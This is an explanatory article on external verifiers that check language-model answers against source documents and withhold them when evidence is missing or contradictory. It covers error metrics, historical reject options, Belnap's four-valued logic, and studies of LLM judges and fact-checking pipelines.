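# External verifiers that withhold AI answers when evidence is insufficient or contradictory

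## What does an external verifier do?

An external verifier is a component, separate from the language model, that checks the model's answer before the user sees it and either releases or withholds it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write just as fluently when they have the facts wrong, so readers can seldom spot a wrong answer by its tone. This makes a verifier useful for chatbots that answer questions about medicine, law or company policy.

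*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation of a verifier in Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives the example of a chatbot that answers staff questions about benefits. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The model drafts a reply saying she is eligible. Before anyone sees the draft, the verifier separates what the employee has stated (full-time, 18 months) from what the draft asserts (eligible), and compares both with a staff handbook rule that anyone who works full-time and has served more than 12 months is eligible. The assertion follows from the rule, so the verifier releases the answer.

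If the draft had been "no, you are not eligible", the same rule would contradict it, and the verifier would withhold it. The company could then block the reply or send it back to the model for a rewrite, along with the rule it broke. If the employee had never mentioned her hours, the rule would not be enough to determine whether she was eligible, and the sensible next step would be to ask her how many hours she works.

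Suppose a full-time employee has served eight months and the draft answer is "no". The rule covers only employees with more than 12 months of service, so a strict verifier can't release a yes or a no until someone adds what applies at 12 months or less. Most people would accept the "no" because they read "if more than 12 months" as "only if more than 12 months".

A claim is a statement small enough to check on its own, such as "you are eligible". Longer answers contain many claims, and a verifier may withhold the whole answer or only the claims that fail. Here, "withhold" covers both answers that fail the check and answers the verifier cannot check.

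### Retrieval, content filters and refusals

An external verifier checks a draft after the model writes it, whereas a retrieval system gives the model documents, such as the handbook page on leave, before it writes. People often confuse the two. Retrieval makes a correct draft more likely but doesn't check the result, so a model can receive the right page and still write "six months" where the page has 12. Verifiers often use retrieval too, to fetch evidence for the check, so the two may well share a database.

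A content filter also checks finished text, but it looks for abuse, dangerous instructions and forbidden topics. It would pass the incorrect answer "You are eligible after six months" because the sentence contains none of these. A filter and a verifier can be used together. AWS, for instance, suggests filtering out off-topic material before it reaches the verifier.

An external verifier withholding an answer is hard to tell apart from the model itself refusing, because the user gets no answer in either case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, distinguish the two by where the decision happens. With an external verifier, the system gives a finished answer a separate score and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. In learned abstention, the model is trained to decline, so answering and declining are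 part of the same behaviour. The external approach gives operators more control because they can move the threshold at any time, while a trained model comes with one rate of answering.

An external verifier isn't always fully independent of the answering model. Some of the scores that Zhang and colleagues review come from that model's own word probabilities or internal activations, so a check built on them may share the model's blind spots. These scores also measure confidence, and they can be computed without checking the answer against the handbook.

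### Supported and true

A claim is supported when it follows from the evidence the verifier consulted. Such a claim can still be false, and the verifier may not find support for every claim that is true.

If the company raised the requirement from 12 months to 24 last week and nobody has updated the handbook, the verifier will still find the reply to the employee with 18 months' service supported, even though it is now false. It can also approve a false reply if she miscounted and has really served ten months, because it takes her figure as given. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". This statement can pass if the rules allow late homework with a doctor's note but have no way to express that a note is fake. An approval covers only the parts of a statement that the system translated into its rules. The system will probably list "fake doctor's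 note" as untranslated, and AWS advises treating that as a warning.

A claim can also be true but unsupported. Suppose the model adds that employees may split their leave into two blocks. The personnel department has allowed this for years, but the handbook doesn't mention it, so a strict verifier withholds the claim.

These two failures need different fixes. If the handbook is out of date, somebody has to update it, because a better check won't correct it. A strict verifier will also withhold some true claims that the documents don't support, and the company can withhold fewer of them by adding documents or accepting weaker evidence. The distinction also matters when reading research. If the people who label a test set mark answers as good whenever the supplied documents support them, the results won't reflect errors in the documents, however often those errors would mislead a real user.

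### Counting the errors

The invented figures below illustrate the usual measures. A model drafts answers to 1,000 questions, 100 of the drafts are bad, and a verifier sorts the drafts as follows.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Withheld | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of answers reaching the verifier that are bad, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad answers that the verifier releases, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good answers that it withholds, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%. Risk is the share of released answers that are wrong, 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

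Risk and false acceptance have the same 20 answers on top and different totals underneath, which makes them easy to mix up. A user cares about risk, since she only ever sees released answers. The false acceptance rate describes the verifier more directly. Write *b* for the base rate, *α* for false acceptance and *β* for false rejection, and the connection is:

coverage = *bα* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *β*)

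risk = *bα* / coverage

So risk depends on the model as well as the verifier. If the same verifier were used with a better model, with a base rate of 1%, risk would fall to about 0.2%. With that model, even a verifier that approved everything would have a risk of 1%, which looks better than the 2.3% in the table.

Risk also doesn't mean much without coverage. Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first seems far safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second correctly answers 72% of all questions, compared with 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison measures how well the models choose which questions to leave unanswered. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only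 the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at equal coverage.

Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors, depending on whether approval or a flag counts as the positive result. If approval is the positive result, a false positive is a bad answer that the verifier let through, and the verifier in the table has a false positive rate of 20%. If a flag is the positive result, a false positive is a good answer that the verifier stopped, and the rate is 5%. A reader who misses the convention may mistake the rate of good answers stopped for the rate of bad answers let through. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

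### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have designed machines to withhold answers since at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Poor printing and electrical noise distort the signal, so a smudged character can resemble two numerals. Chow therefore let the machine reject a character instead of naming a numeral. In a simple version, the machine scores the signal against every possible character and rejects it when the two best scores are too close. Chow also worked out the best possible rule for when to reject, given how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

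By 1970 Chow was studying the tradeoff between errors and rejections in character recognition. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection. Under the best rule, the machine reads a character only if the most probable candidate has a probability of at least 1 − *t*, where *t* is a chosen threshold. The error rate then cannot exceed *t*, but the machine also rejects characters it would have read correctly. As *t* is lowered, it rejects more of these for each additional error it prevents. At *t* = 0.05, the machine would read 95 out of 100 borderline characters correctly, so rejecting 100 of them prevents five errors but also discards 95 correct readings.

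The 1970 paper in Agrawala's collection also contains a more surprising result. If *R*(*t*) is the share of characters rejected at threshold *t*, the error rate is

*E*(*t*) = −∫₀ᵗ *s* d*R*(*s*)

When the threshold rises slightly above *s*, the machine starts to read a few characters that it used to reject, and each of those is wrong with probability *s*. Adding up the errors from each such increase gives the error rate. This is useful because people have to inspect the output to find errors, while the machine can count its own rejections. However, the method works only if the probabilities are right. Chow knew that designers usually work from assumed probabilities, and proposed testing those assumptions by comparing the predicted curve with the observed one.

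Chow's reject option lacks the separate check of an external verifier, because the same system reads the character and judges whether the reading is safe. Separate checking has another precedent in work on software errors. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) studied how to check a program's output one result at a time. This approach is attractive because checking a result can be much easier than finding it. Solving an equation may take hours, while substituting the solution back to see whether it fits takes a moment.

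*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's original definition of a checker. A checker receives a program, one input and a confidence level *k*. It must report "BUGGY" if the program's output on that input is wrong, and "CORRECT" if the program is right on every input, in each case with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. At *k* = 10, the chance of a mistake is below one in a thousand. By design, either verdict is allowed when the program is right on this input but wrong on another.

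Their example is modular exponentiation, the operation underlying RSA encryption, which raises a number to a power, divides the result by another number and keeps the remainder. Suppose a program reports that 3⁵ leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. The checker picks a random exponent, say 2, and has the program compute the remainders of 3² and 3⁷, which are 2 and 3. Since 3⁵ × 3² = 3⁷, the product of the first two remainders must also leave 3 when divided by 7, and it does, because 5 × 2 = 10. If the program had reported 4 for 3⁵, the product would have been 8, which leaves 1, and the checker would have detected the error. This works only if the program computes the two extra remainders correctly. The full checker therefore first tests that the program is right on most inputs, and it repeats its checks with new random numbers.

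It also takes little computation. The number of multiplications grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the exponent, whereas the fastest known way of computing the power needed a number that grows with the logarithm. For an exponent 1,000 binary digits long, that is roughly ten multiplications instead of a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

Blum's definition lets anyone write the program, by any method, as long as it always halts. Someone checking a language model can trust it just as little, but doesn't have the exact problem statement that Blum's definition relies on. Modular exponentiation has one correct output for each input and an identity to test it against, while a question about parental leave has neither until somebody turns the handbook into rules. For many questions, nobody can write such rules.

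Current verifiers rely on three sources of assurance. Logical proof shows that a claim follows from written rules, and it always holds if the rules and the translation of the claim into logic are correct. Statistical calibration uses answers with known labels, called a calibration set, to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen limit with a stated probability, provided that later questions resemble those in the set. Measured accuracy is a count of the verifier's mistakes on labelled examples, and it does not guarantee similar performance on new ones.

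## How does a verifier tell missing evidence from contradictory evidence?

A verifier may fail to confirm a claim because the documents don't cover the subject or because they contradict each other. A single score for how well the evidence supports the claim can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a chatbot tells an employee that she can take parental leave after 12 months of service. If the verifier finds only a page about dental insurance, it might score the claim at 0.5 because the page provides no evidence either way. If it finds one page that sets the requirement at 12 months and another that sets it at 24, it might also score the claim at 0.5 because one page supports the claim and the other contradicts it.

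A verifier that returns only "supported" or "not supported" merges even more cases. "Not supported" covers both of these cases, as well as the one where the only relevant page sets the requirement at 24 months and so refutes the claim.

Missing and contradictory evidence need different responses. When evidence is missing, the verifier should look for more, by searching again or asking the user. More searching often won't settle a contradiction, since the conflicting pages will still be there. Someone has to work out which page applies, for instance by checking which is newer. For the company, a gap means that somebody should write a page, while a contradiction usually means that an existing page is wrong and may already be misleading people.

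### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that collect information from several sources, some of them mistaken. Such a computer records what its sources have told it about each statement. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) describes the four possible states: only positive information, only negative information, contradictory information, or no information. Belnap called the first two "told true" and "told false". A statement can be "told true" and still be false, just as a supported claim can.

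Each of the four values indicates whether there is evidence for the claim and whether there is evidence against it. Here is the parental leave claim under each combination.

| Pages the verifier finds | Evidence for? | Evidence against? | Value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, requiring 12 months | Yes | No | True | Release the claim |
| One page, requiring 24 months | No | Yes | False | Withhold or correct it |
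| Only a page on dental insurance | No | No | Neither | Look for the page on leave |
| One page requiring 12 months, another requiring 24 | Yes | Yes | Both | Find out which page applies |

The second question needs evidence of its own. The dental page doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't count against it either.

Classical logic handles the last row badly because every statement follows from a contradiction. If a handbook had two incompatible leave requirements, a verifier using classical logic could derive that interns get company cars. Belnap's logic blocks that inference, so the contradiction affects only the claims that depend on it. The AWS verifier also separates the two undecided cases, returning Satisfiable when evidence is missing and Impossible when it is contradictory.

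A verifier must use the four values to decide whether to release or withhold an answer. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) lists the four possible rules for a verifier that always releases "true" and always withholds "false".

| Rule | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Any evidence for the claim is enough | Withhold | Release |
| Any evidence against the claim defeats it | Release | Withhold |
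| Only uncontested evidence for the claim is enough | Withhold | Withhold |
| Only uncontested evidence against the claim defeats it | Release | Release |

A strict verifier accepts a claim only if some evidence supports it and none contradicts it. Some tools flag only claims that conflict with the documents and release every other claim, even those with no supporting evidence. Such a tool would release the parental leave claim if it found only the dental page.

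A verifier can also lose the distinction between missing and contradictory evidence when it combines claims. An answer that joins two claims has supporting evidence only if both claims do, and opposing evidence if either claim does. Suppose the documents contradict each other about one claim and don't cover the other. The answer then has opposing evidence but no supporting evidence, so the verifier marks it false, although the documents refute neither claim on its own. A verifier can avoid this by keeping a separate value for each claim.

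Four values may not be enough when verifiers report to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives reports from several of Belnap's computers. If one computer reports a statement as "true" and another as "both", none of the four values represents what the server has been told. The server could record "both", but it would then lose the fact that one computer had found no contradiction.

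### Asking a model to verify and to refute

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) put Belnap's two questions to language models acting as judges. One prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct, and the judge must end with "verified" or "cannot verify". A separate prompt asks whether the answer can be refuted, and the judge must end with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The judge answers each prompt three times, and the majority answer is used.

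The researchers used 400 question-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the answers in each set were correct. The judges were three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones (Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku). For comparison, the researchers also asked each model a single true-or-false question about each answer.

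The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. An F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives a verdict with what share of the answers that deserve that verdict it catches. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 here. The score excludes pairs for which the judge returned "both" or "neither".

| Test and judges | Macro-F1, one question | Macro-F1, two questions | Pairs judged true or false, two questions |
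|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA, large models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, asking two questions raised macro-F1 by about 0.06 and lowered the share of pairs with a definite verdict by about 0.46. It also used about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) and took nearly three times as long.

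It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from asking two questions, because the two-question judge could also skip almost half the pairs, while the single-question judge had to rule on all of them. Most judges would probably score better if they could skip their hardest pairs. A fairer test would let the single-question judge skip the same number of pairs, starting with those it was least confident about. This would follow Zhang and colleagues' advice to compare systems at equal coverage.

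Allen and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of pairs with a definite verdict, so it also counts refuted answers, which a verifier would withhold. The judges found only 19% to 23% of the answers true, although half were correct. A strict verifier built on these verdicts would have withheld at least 53% of the correct answers. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

"Both" was more common than "neither" overall. Large and smaller models alike returned "both" for about 30% of pairs, but the large models returned "neither" for about 11% and the smaller models for about 20%. Results also differed greatly by model family. On SimpleQA, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis, the two GPT models averaged 59% "both" and almost no "neither", the Claude models 20% "both" and 30% "neither", and the Llama models 53% "both" and 3% "neither".

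### When the judge contradicts itself

These figures don't measure how often sources disagree. The judges were given no documents and relied on what they had learned in training. The benchmark also classified every answer in the test as either right or wrong. When a judge both verified and refuted an answer, the most likely explanation is that the judge was inconsistent.

Much of that inconsistency seems to come from the prompts. Allen and colleagues tried three versions, and their detailed results give these averages across the six models:

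| Prompt | GPQA: both | GPQA: neither | SimpleQA: both | SimpleQA: neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short, direct question | 11% | 14% | 8% | 29% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 49% | 2% | 44% | 11% |
| Step-by-step analysis with examples | 40% | 3% | 31% | 12% |

With the short prompt, "neither" was more common than "both", which reverses the overall finding. GPT-4o's rate of "both" on GPQA rose from 8% with the short prompt to 50% with step-by-step analysis. The longer prompts may cause this increase because they include instructions to argue a side, and a model that argues well can often argue either one. In the verification prompt, the judge's stated goal isn't to find fault, while in the refutation prompt it is to build a case that the answer is wrong.

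Users of this test should therefore first try it on questions with settled answers. If the judge often returns "both" for those, the same verdict on a new question is weak evidence of a real conflict.

A verdict of "neither" can also mislead. In another part of the study, GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Allen and colleagues attribute this to real medical ambiguity, since low doses protect the heart in some people but carry a risk of bleeding in others. A verifier that read medical papers might well have found evidence on both sides and returned "both".

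The aspirin claim came from a demonstration in which the judge checked written rules about medicines. The researchers entered 228 statements, including some deliberately false rules, and the system derived 712 more. It found 92 contradictions between the rules and the judge. For example, some rules implied that opioids aren't addictive. Such a contradiction is easier to act on because a pharmacist can look up the rule and compare it with the judge's objection. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the demonstration doesn't show how many naturally occurring errors the method would catch.

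Allen and colleagues also suggest fetching documents for the judge, with separate searches for supporting and refuting evidence, but leave this to future work. A "both" verdict would then be more informative, because a person could read the documents on each side.

### Sufficient context

When a system does retrieve documents, it can check whether they are enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of documents sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it may still be wrong because the documents may be wrong.

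One example is the question of which country Ali lives in. A document that places him in Paris isn't sufficient, because he could live in Paris, Texas. If the document also says he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient.

Joren and colleagues class contradictory documents as insufficient, along with incomplete and inconclusive ones. A rater that follows their definition should therefore give the same label to the dental page and to the two conflicting leave pages. A strict verifier can use that label to withhold the answer in both cases, but the label doesn't show whether to search again or resolve a conflict.

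Language models can apply the definition fairly well. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. They don't report accuracy separately for contradictory documents.

A verifier that withheld every answer lacking sufficient context would also withhold many correct ones. When the context was insufficient, the models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, sometimes because they had learned the missing fact in training and sometimes because they guessed correctly between two options.

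Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. A simple statistical model turned the two into a score, and the system withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of released answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The sufficiency label gave no improvement in one case, Google's Gemma model on a set of multi-step questions.

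When evidence is missing, a further search can help a lot. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge each option of 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as true, false or unknown. Whenever it chose "unknown", the system looked up definitions and synonyms for that option in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the model judged all the options for that question again. Its accuracy on single options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. Part of that gain comes from answering more often, because the researchers counted every "unknown" as an error. Like the sufficiency label, "unknown" can mean either a gap or a conflict in the evidence, and a dictionary lookup is better suited to gaps.

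### Undecided verdicts in fact-checking

Fact-checking research treats missing evidence and contradictory evidence as separate verdicts, and systems have done very badly on both. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which seven systems checked 1,000 real-world claims against stored web pages. Each system had to label a claim as supported, refuted, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It scored a point only if it chose the right label and retrieved more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence.

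The best score was 0.10 on "not enough evidence" and 0.06 on "conflicting evidence", and four of the seven systems scored zero on both. Average scores were also low on refuted claims (0.28) and supported claims (0.22), but the two undecided verdicts were much harder.

Only 42 of the 1,000 test claims lacked enough evidence and only 17 had conflicting evidence, so a score of 0.06 means about one claim. Refuted claims made up 72% of the test, so a system gains by guessing "refuted" when in doubt. Some teams stopped predicting the two undecided verdicts. A low score can also come from a poor search, since a correct label scores zero without the right evidence.

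A smaller human evaluation avoids part of this problem. Evaluators read the evidence that the systems had retrieved for about 200 claims and chose their own verdicts. The systems had given the same verdict for about 80% of the claims that evaluators marked "supported" or "refuted", but for only 24% of those marked "not enough evidence" and 6% of those marked "conflicting evidence".

When people judged the evidence for a claim to be conflicting, the systems most often chose "refuted". That mistake wouldn't change a strict verifier's decision, because it would withhold the claim under either label. Choosing "supported" when the evidence is conflicting or insufficient is worse, because the verifier would then release the claim. The systems did this for 24% of the claims that people judged to have conflicting evidence and 30% of those they judged to have too little.

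A "not enough evidence" verdict can also come from a fault in the verifier. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced 293 claims through a fact-checker built on a small language model. They first gave it small collections of the annotators' own evidence to make the search easy. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the documents should have settled. For 33 of them, the model had been given all the necessary evidence.

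In 15 of these cases the model declined to decide. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic rules overturned it. One rule requires a "supported" verdict to rest on at least one passage that the model marked as supporting. Another requires the "conflicting evidence" verdict whenever the model marked passages on both sides, and forbids it otherwise. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

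One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them, and the model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim but mistakenly gave the verdict "supported". The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although no evidence was missing.

Searching again can't fix such errors. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several methods that let the model run further searches. These methods used two to nine times as many model calls but didn't consistently improve accuracy. A verifier should therefore record separately whether it found no evidence, found a conflict or failed one of its own checks.

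Missing evidence became harder to recognise when the researchers replaced the small collections with the full ones, including about 21 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. For the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those whose correct label was "not enough information". A large collection nearly always contains something that resembles the claim, and the model may have mistaken this for evidence.

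This study diagnoses one system, whose developers had already used the 293 claims while building it. Only 13 of the web claims belonged to the two undecided classes, too few to tell how well the system separates them.

### Real disagreement and apparent conflict

Two documents can seem to contradict each other when both are correct. Akhtar and colleagues cite a politician's 2020 claim that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures are compatible, and whether they support the claim depends on which years it covers. The competition's label for this claim, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", also covers sources that really disagree, so a verifier could assign the correct label without determining whether the sources contradict each other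 or only seem to.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories from earlier work by Cattan and colleagues. Retrieved documents may agree, complement each other, express conflicting opinions or research results, include outdated information, or include misinformation. People can apply these categories quite consistently. Reviewers agreed on the category for 95% of the examples they screened for the benchmark.

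The researchers trained four language models to write notes before answering. In the notes, the model rates how much each document helps answer the question, then chooses one of the five categories. It then either answers with citations or refuses for lack of evidence. This is a form of learned abstention because the same model writes the notes and the answer, but an external verifier could use the same categories.

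On a benchmark of 736 questions, 128 of which the models should have refused, the untrained models had F1 scores for refusals of at most 0.43. A model that refused every question would have scored about 0.30. All four trained models scored at least 0.83. The score measures whether a model refuses the right questions, so a model can do well while confusing one kind of conflict with another.

The right response depends on the cause of the conflict:

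- **Dates.** If a 2026 memo raises the leave requirement from 12 months to 24, the verifier should follow the memo and treat the old handbook page as outdated. Mishra and colleagues train their models to recognise such cases. The rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' system make no exception for dates. If the model marks the old page as supporting a claim and the new one as refuting it, the only verdict it may give is "conflicting evidence". If it correctly trusts the memo and answers "refuted", the rules change this to "not enough information".

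- **Definitions.** One page may count service from the day an employee starts, and another from the end of her probation. Both can give a correct figure, but for different things. None of the five categories is specifically about definitions. Joren and colleagues come closer with a question about which sport Mia plays, where the documents describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this as sufficient, because the documents answer the question for either Mia. A verifier could then release an answer that covers both, or ask which one the user means.

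- **Unreliable sources.** A verifier that counts documents can go wrong when many websites copy the same false statement. Mishra and colleagues label the quality of each source by its web address. This is a rough guide, since a reputable site can publish an error and an obscure one can be right.

- **Real disagreement.** Experts may read the same evidence differently, and good studies may reach opposite results. No further check of dates, definitions or sources will produce a single right answer. Mishra and colleagues therefore expect a balanced summary here, whereas they expect one definite conclusion when a source is outdated or false.

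A verifier that withheld every answer on which sources disagree would withhold too much. It can often prompt the model for a narrower claim instead. There is evidence for and against "aspirin is safe for the heart", but the same evidence could support "low-dose aspirin protects the heart in some people and carries a risk of bleeding in others".

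## How does a verifier check claims against source texts?

A verifier for text usually works in six steps. It splits the draft answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, looks for evidence, judges whether the evidence entails the claim, combines the verdicts, and applies a rule to decide what to release. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim.

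### One answer from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks how parental leave works, and the model drafts this answer: "Parental leave lasts 16 weeks. It is paid at 80% of your salary, and you have to apply six weeks before it starts." The handbook page reads: "Parental leave lasts sixteen weeks. The company pays 80% of salary for the first ten weeks. Employees must apply at least six weeks before the leave starts."

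The draft contains three claims about parental leave, covering its length, pay and notice period. The last two refer to the leave as "it", which is unclear outside the draft, so they become "The company pays 80% of salary during parental leave" and "Employees have to apply for parental leave six weeks before it starts". The verifier then searches the handbook and finds the relevant page.

The claims about length and notice follow from the page, but the claim about pay doesn't, because the page specifies 80% pay for only ten of the sixteen weeks. Another page might cover the remaining six, so the verdict on pay is "insufficient evidence".

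If the release rule requires every claim to be supported, the verifier withholds the whole draft. If the rule applies to each claim separately, the employee is correctly told that leave lasts 16 weeks and that she has to apply six weeks ahead, but she learns nothing about pay.

Each step has a typical error. The table counts false acceptance and false rejection per claim.

| Step | Typical error | In the example | Usual result |
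|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Overlooking a claim | Nobody checks the claim about pay | False acceptance |
| Rewrite | Misreading a pronoun | "It" becomes sick leave | False rejection |
| Search | Missing the right page | Only the sick leave page turns up | False rejection |
| Judge | Taking similar wording for support | The page mentions 80%, so the pay claim passes | False acceptance |
| Combine | Averaging the scores | Two strong claims hide the weak one | False acceptance |
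| Release | Withholding too much | Two correct claims go with the bad one | False rejection |

Some of these errors can also cause false acceptance, for instance when a search misses the one page that contradicts a claim.

### What splitting changes

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) splits biomedical answers into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease" becomes two triples, one linking vitamin B12 to homocysteine and another linking homocysteine to heart disease. A reader can then see which of the two claims lacks support.

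Some claims change meaning when they are converted into triples. In one example, "DMRT1 is a sex-determining gene" becomes "DMRT1, associated with, sex determination". An association is easier to support than a cause, so the verifier could accept the original claim on evidence that is too weak for it. Another sentence describes a protein that represses a second protein "in response to SRC activation". In one of the resulting triples, SRC activation induces the first protein, a claim that isn't in the original sentence. If the verifier finds no evidence for that triple, it may withhold a correct claim.

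Splitting a text can also expose errors that a judge misses when reading it as a whole. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a verifier that their company sells, which breaks claims into parts and has three language models check them. Among summaries of CNN news articles, it caught 33 of the 57 that were unsupported, while one of its component models caught 21 when it read each summary whole. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time, which isolated errors such as a wrong date or two swapped names.

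On claims from Wikipedia, the same system kept only 71% of the supported ones, while the component model kept 88%. It often rejected fair paraphrases or withheld claims because a trivial detail was missing. A verifier that checks more parts has more chances to reject a claim, rightly or wrongly.

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the retrieved text, instead of the answer, into short facts. It then drafts an answer, scores how well the facts support it, and rewrites drafts that score poorly. On 1,000 questions with short answers, accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 63.6% when the system scored drafts against the unsplit text. But in a sample of 100 questions, the median answer shrank from 71 tokens to 2, so much of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better checking. On 1,000 biomedical yes/no/maybe questions, the gain was only 1.4 points.

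### Where the errors arise

A verifier may get a claim wrong because of an error in the search, the judge or the rules applied afterwards. Pavlíček and colleagues counted the errors at each stage, on claims for which annotators had identified evidence.

| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search missed the evidence | 0 | 28 |
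| System found it but dropped it before judging | 2 | 3 |
| Judge had all the evidence, final verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

A better search could have fixed almost none of the errors with the small collections. Most errors with the full collections occurred when some evidence was missing. For web claims, the full-collection figures measure only whether the system retrieved the pages that annotators cited, and it can retrieve a page without the relevant passage.

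More searching did little to supply the missing evidence. In the full collections, two methods of planning follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. An agent that chose its own searches gave the judge complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search did. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search scored 55.7%, a difference within the margin of error, although the agent used about nine model calls per claim.

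The judge's errors often occurred because it required the evidence to state a conclusion explicitly. When one source described a film as science fiction, the judge did not infer that it wasn't a horror film. In four cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge found that the passages didn't address the event itself. A refuted claim is still withheld under this strict standard, though for insufficient evidence rather than contradiction, but a true claim is wrongly rejected.

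The previous section described automatic rules that caused some of the wrong "not enough information" verdicts. Across the 293 claims, these rules overturned 24 verdicts. Ten changed from right to wrong, five changed from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after.

One rule caused seven of the ten harmful changes. It looks for reporting verbs, then checks whether the source establishes who said what and when. The word "declared" triggered it for a claim about the date of a county's first coronavirus case. It also treated the noun "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states".

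Changing the judge didn't remove these problems. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The final verdict was "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of them, depending on the model. The small model from the main study had the lowest count, and a model more than ten times its size had 28. The researchers didn't confirm that the evidence in this test was complete. Rerunning the same judge on identical requests changed 20 of 293 verdicts, so a difference of a few points between two systems may be noise.

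### Small trained judges and prompted judges

A small entailment model compares a claim with a source and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, has a verifier called HaluGate that combines several small models. One marks the words in an answer that the source doesn't support, such as "1950" given as the year the Eiffel Tower was built. An entailment model then labels each marked phrase as a contradiction, as unverifiable or as a false alarm.

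On its own, the marking model misses nearly half of the unsupported material, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can reduce false rejections by clearing wrong flags, but it can't reduce false acceptances because it checks only the phrases already marked. The advantage of this check is speed, since it adds about a tenth of a second, whereas vLLM estimates two to five seconds for a large model as judge. Operators can have HaluGate block a flagged answer or just attach a warning.

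The accuracy of small models depends heavily on their training data. González and colleagues report earlier results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. DeBERTa, a widely used small model, had an F1 score of 0.40 after training on general text and 0.74 after medical examples were added. TripleCheck, which uses a large language model for part of the judging, scored 0.70.

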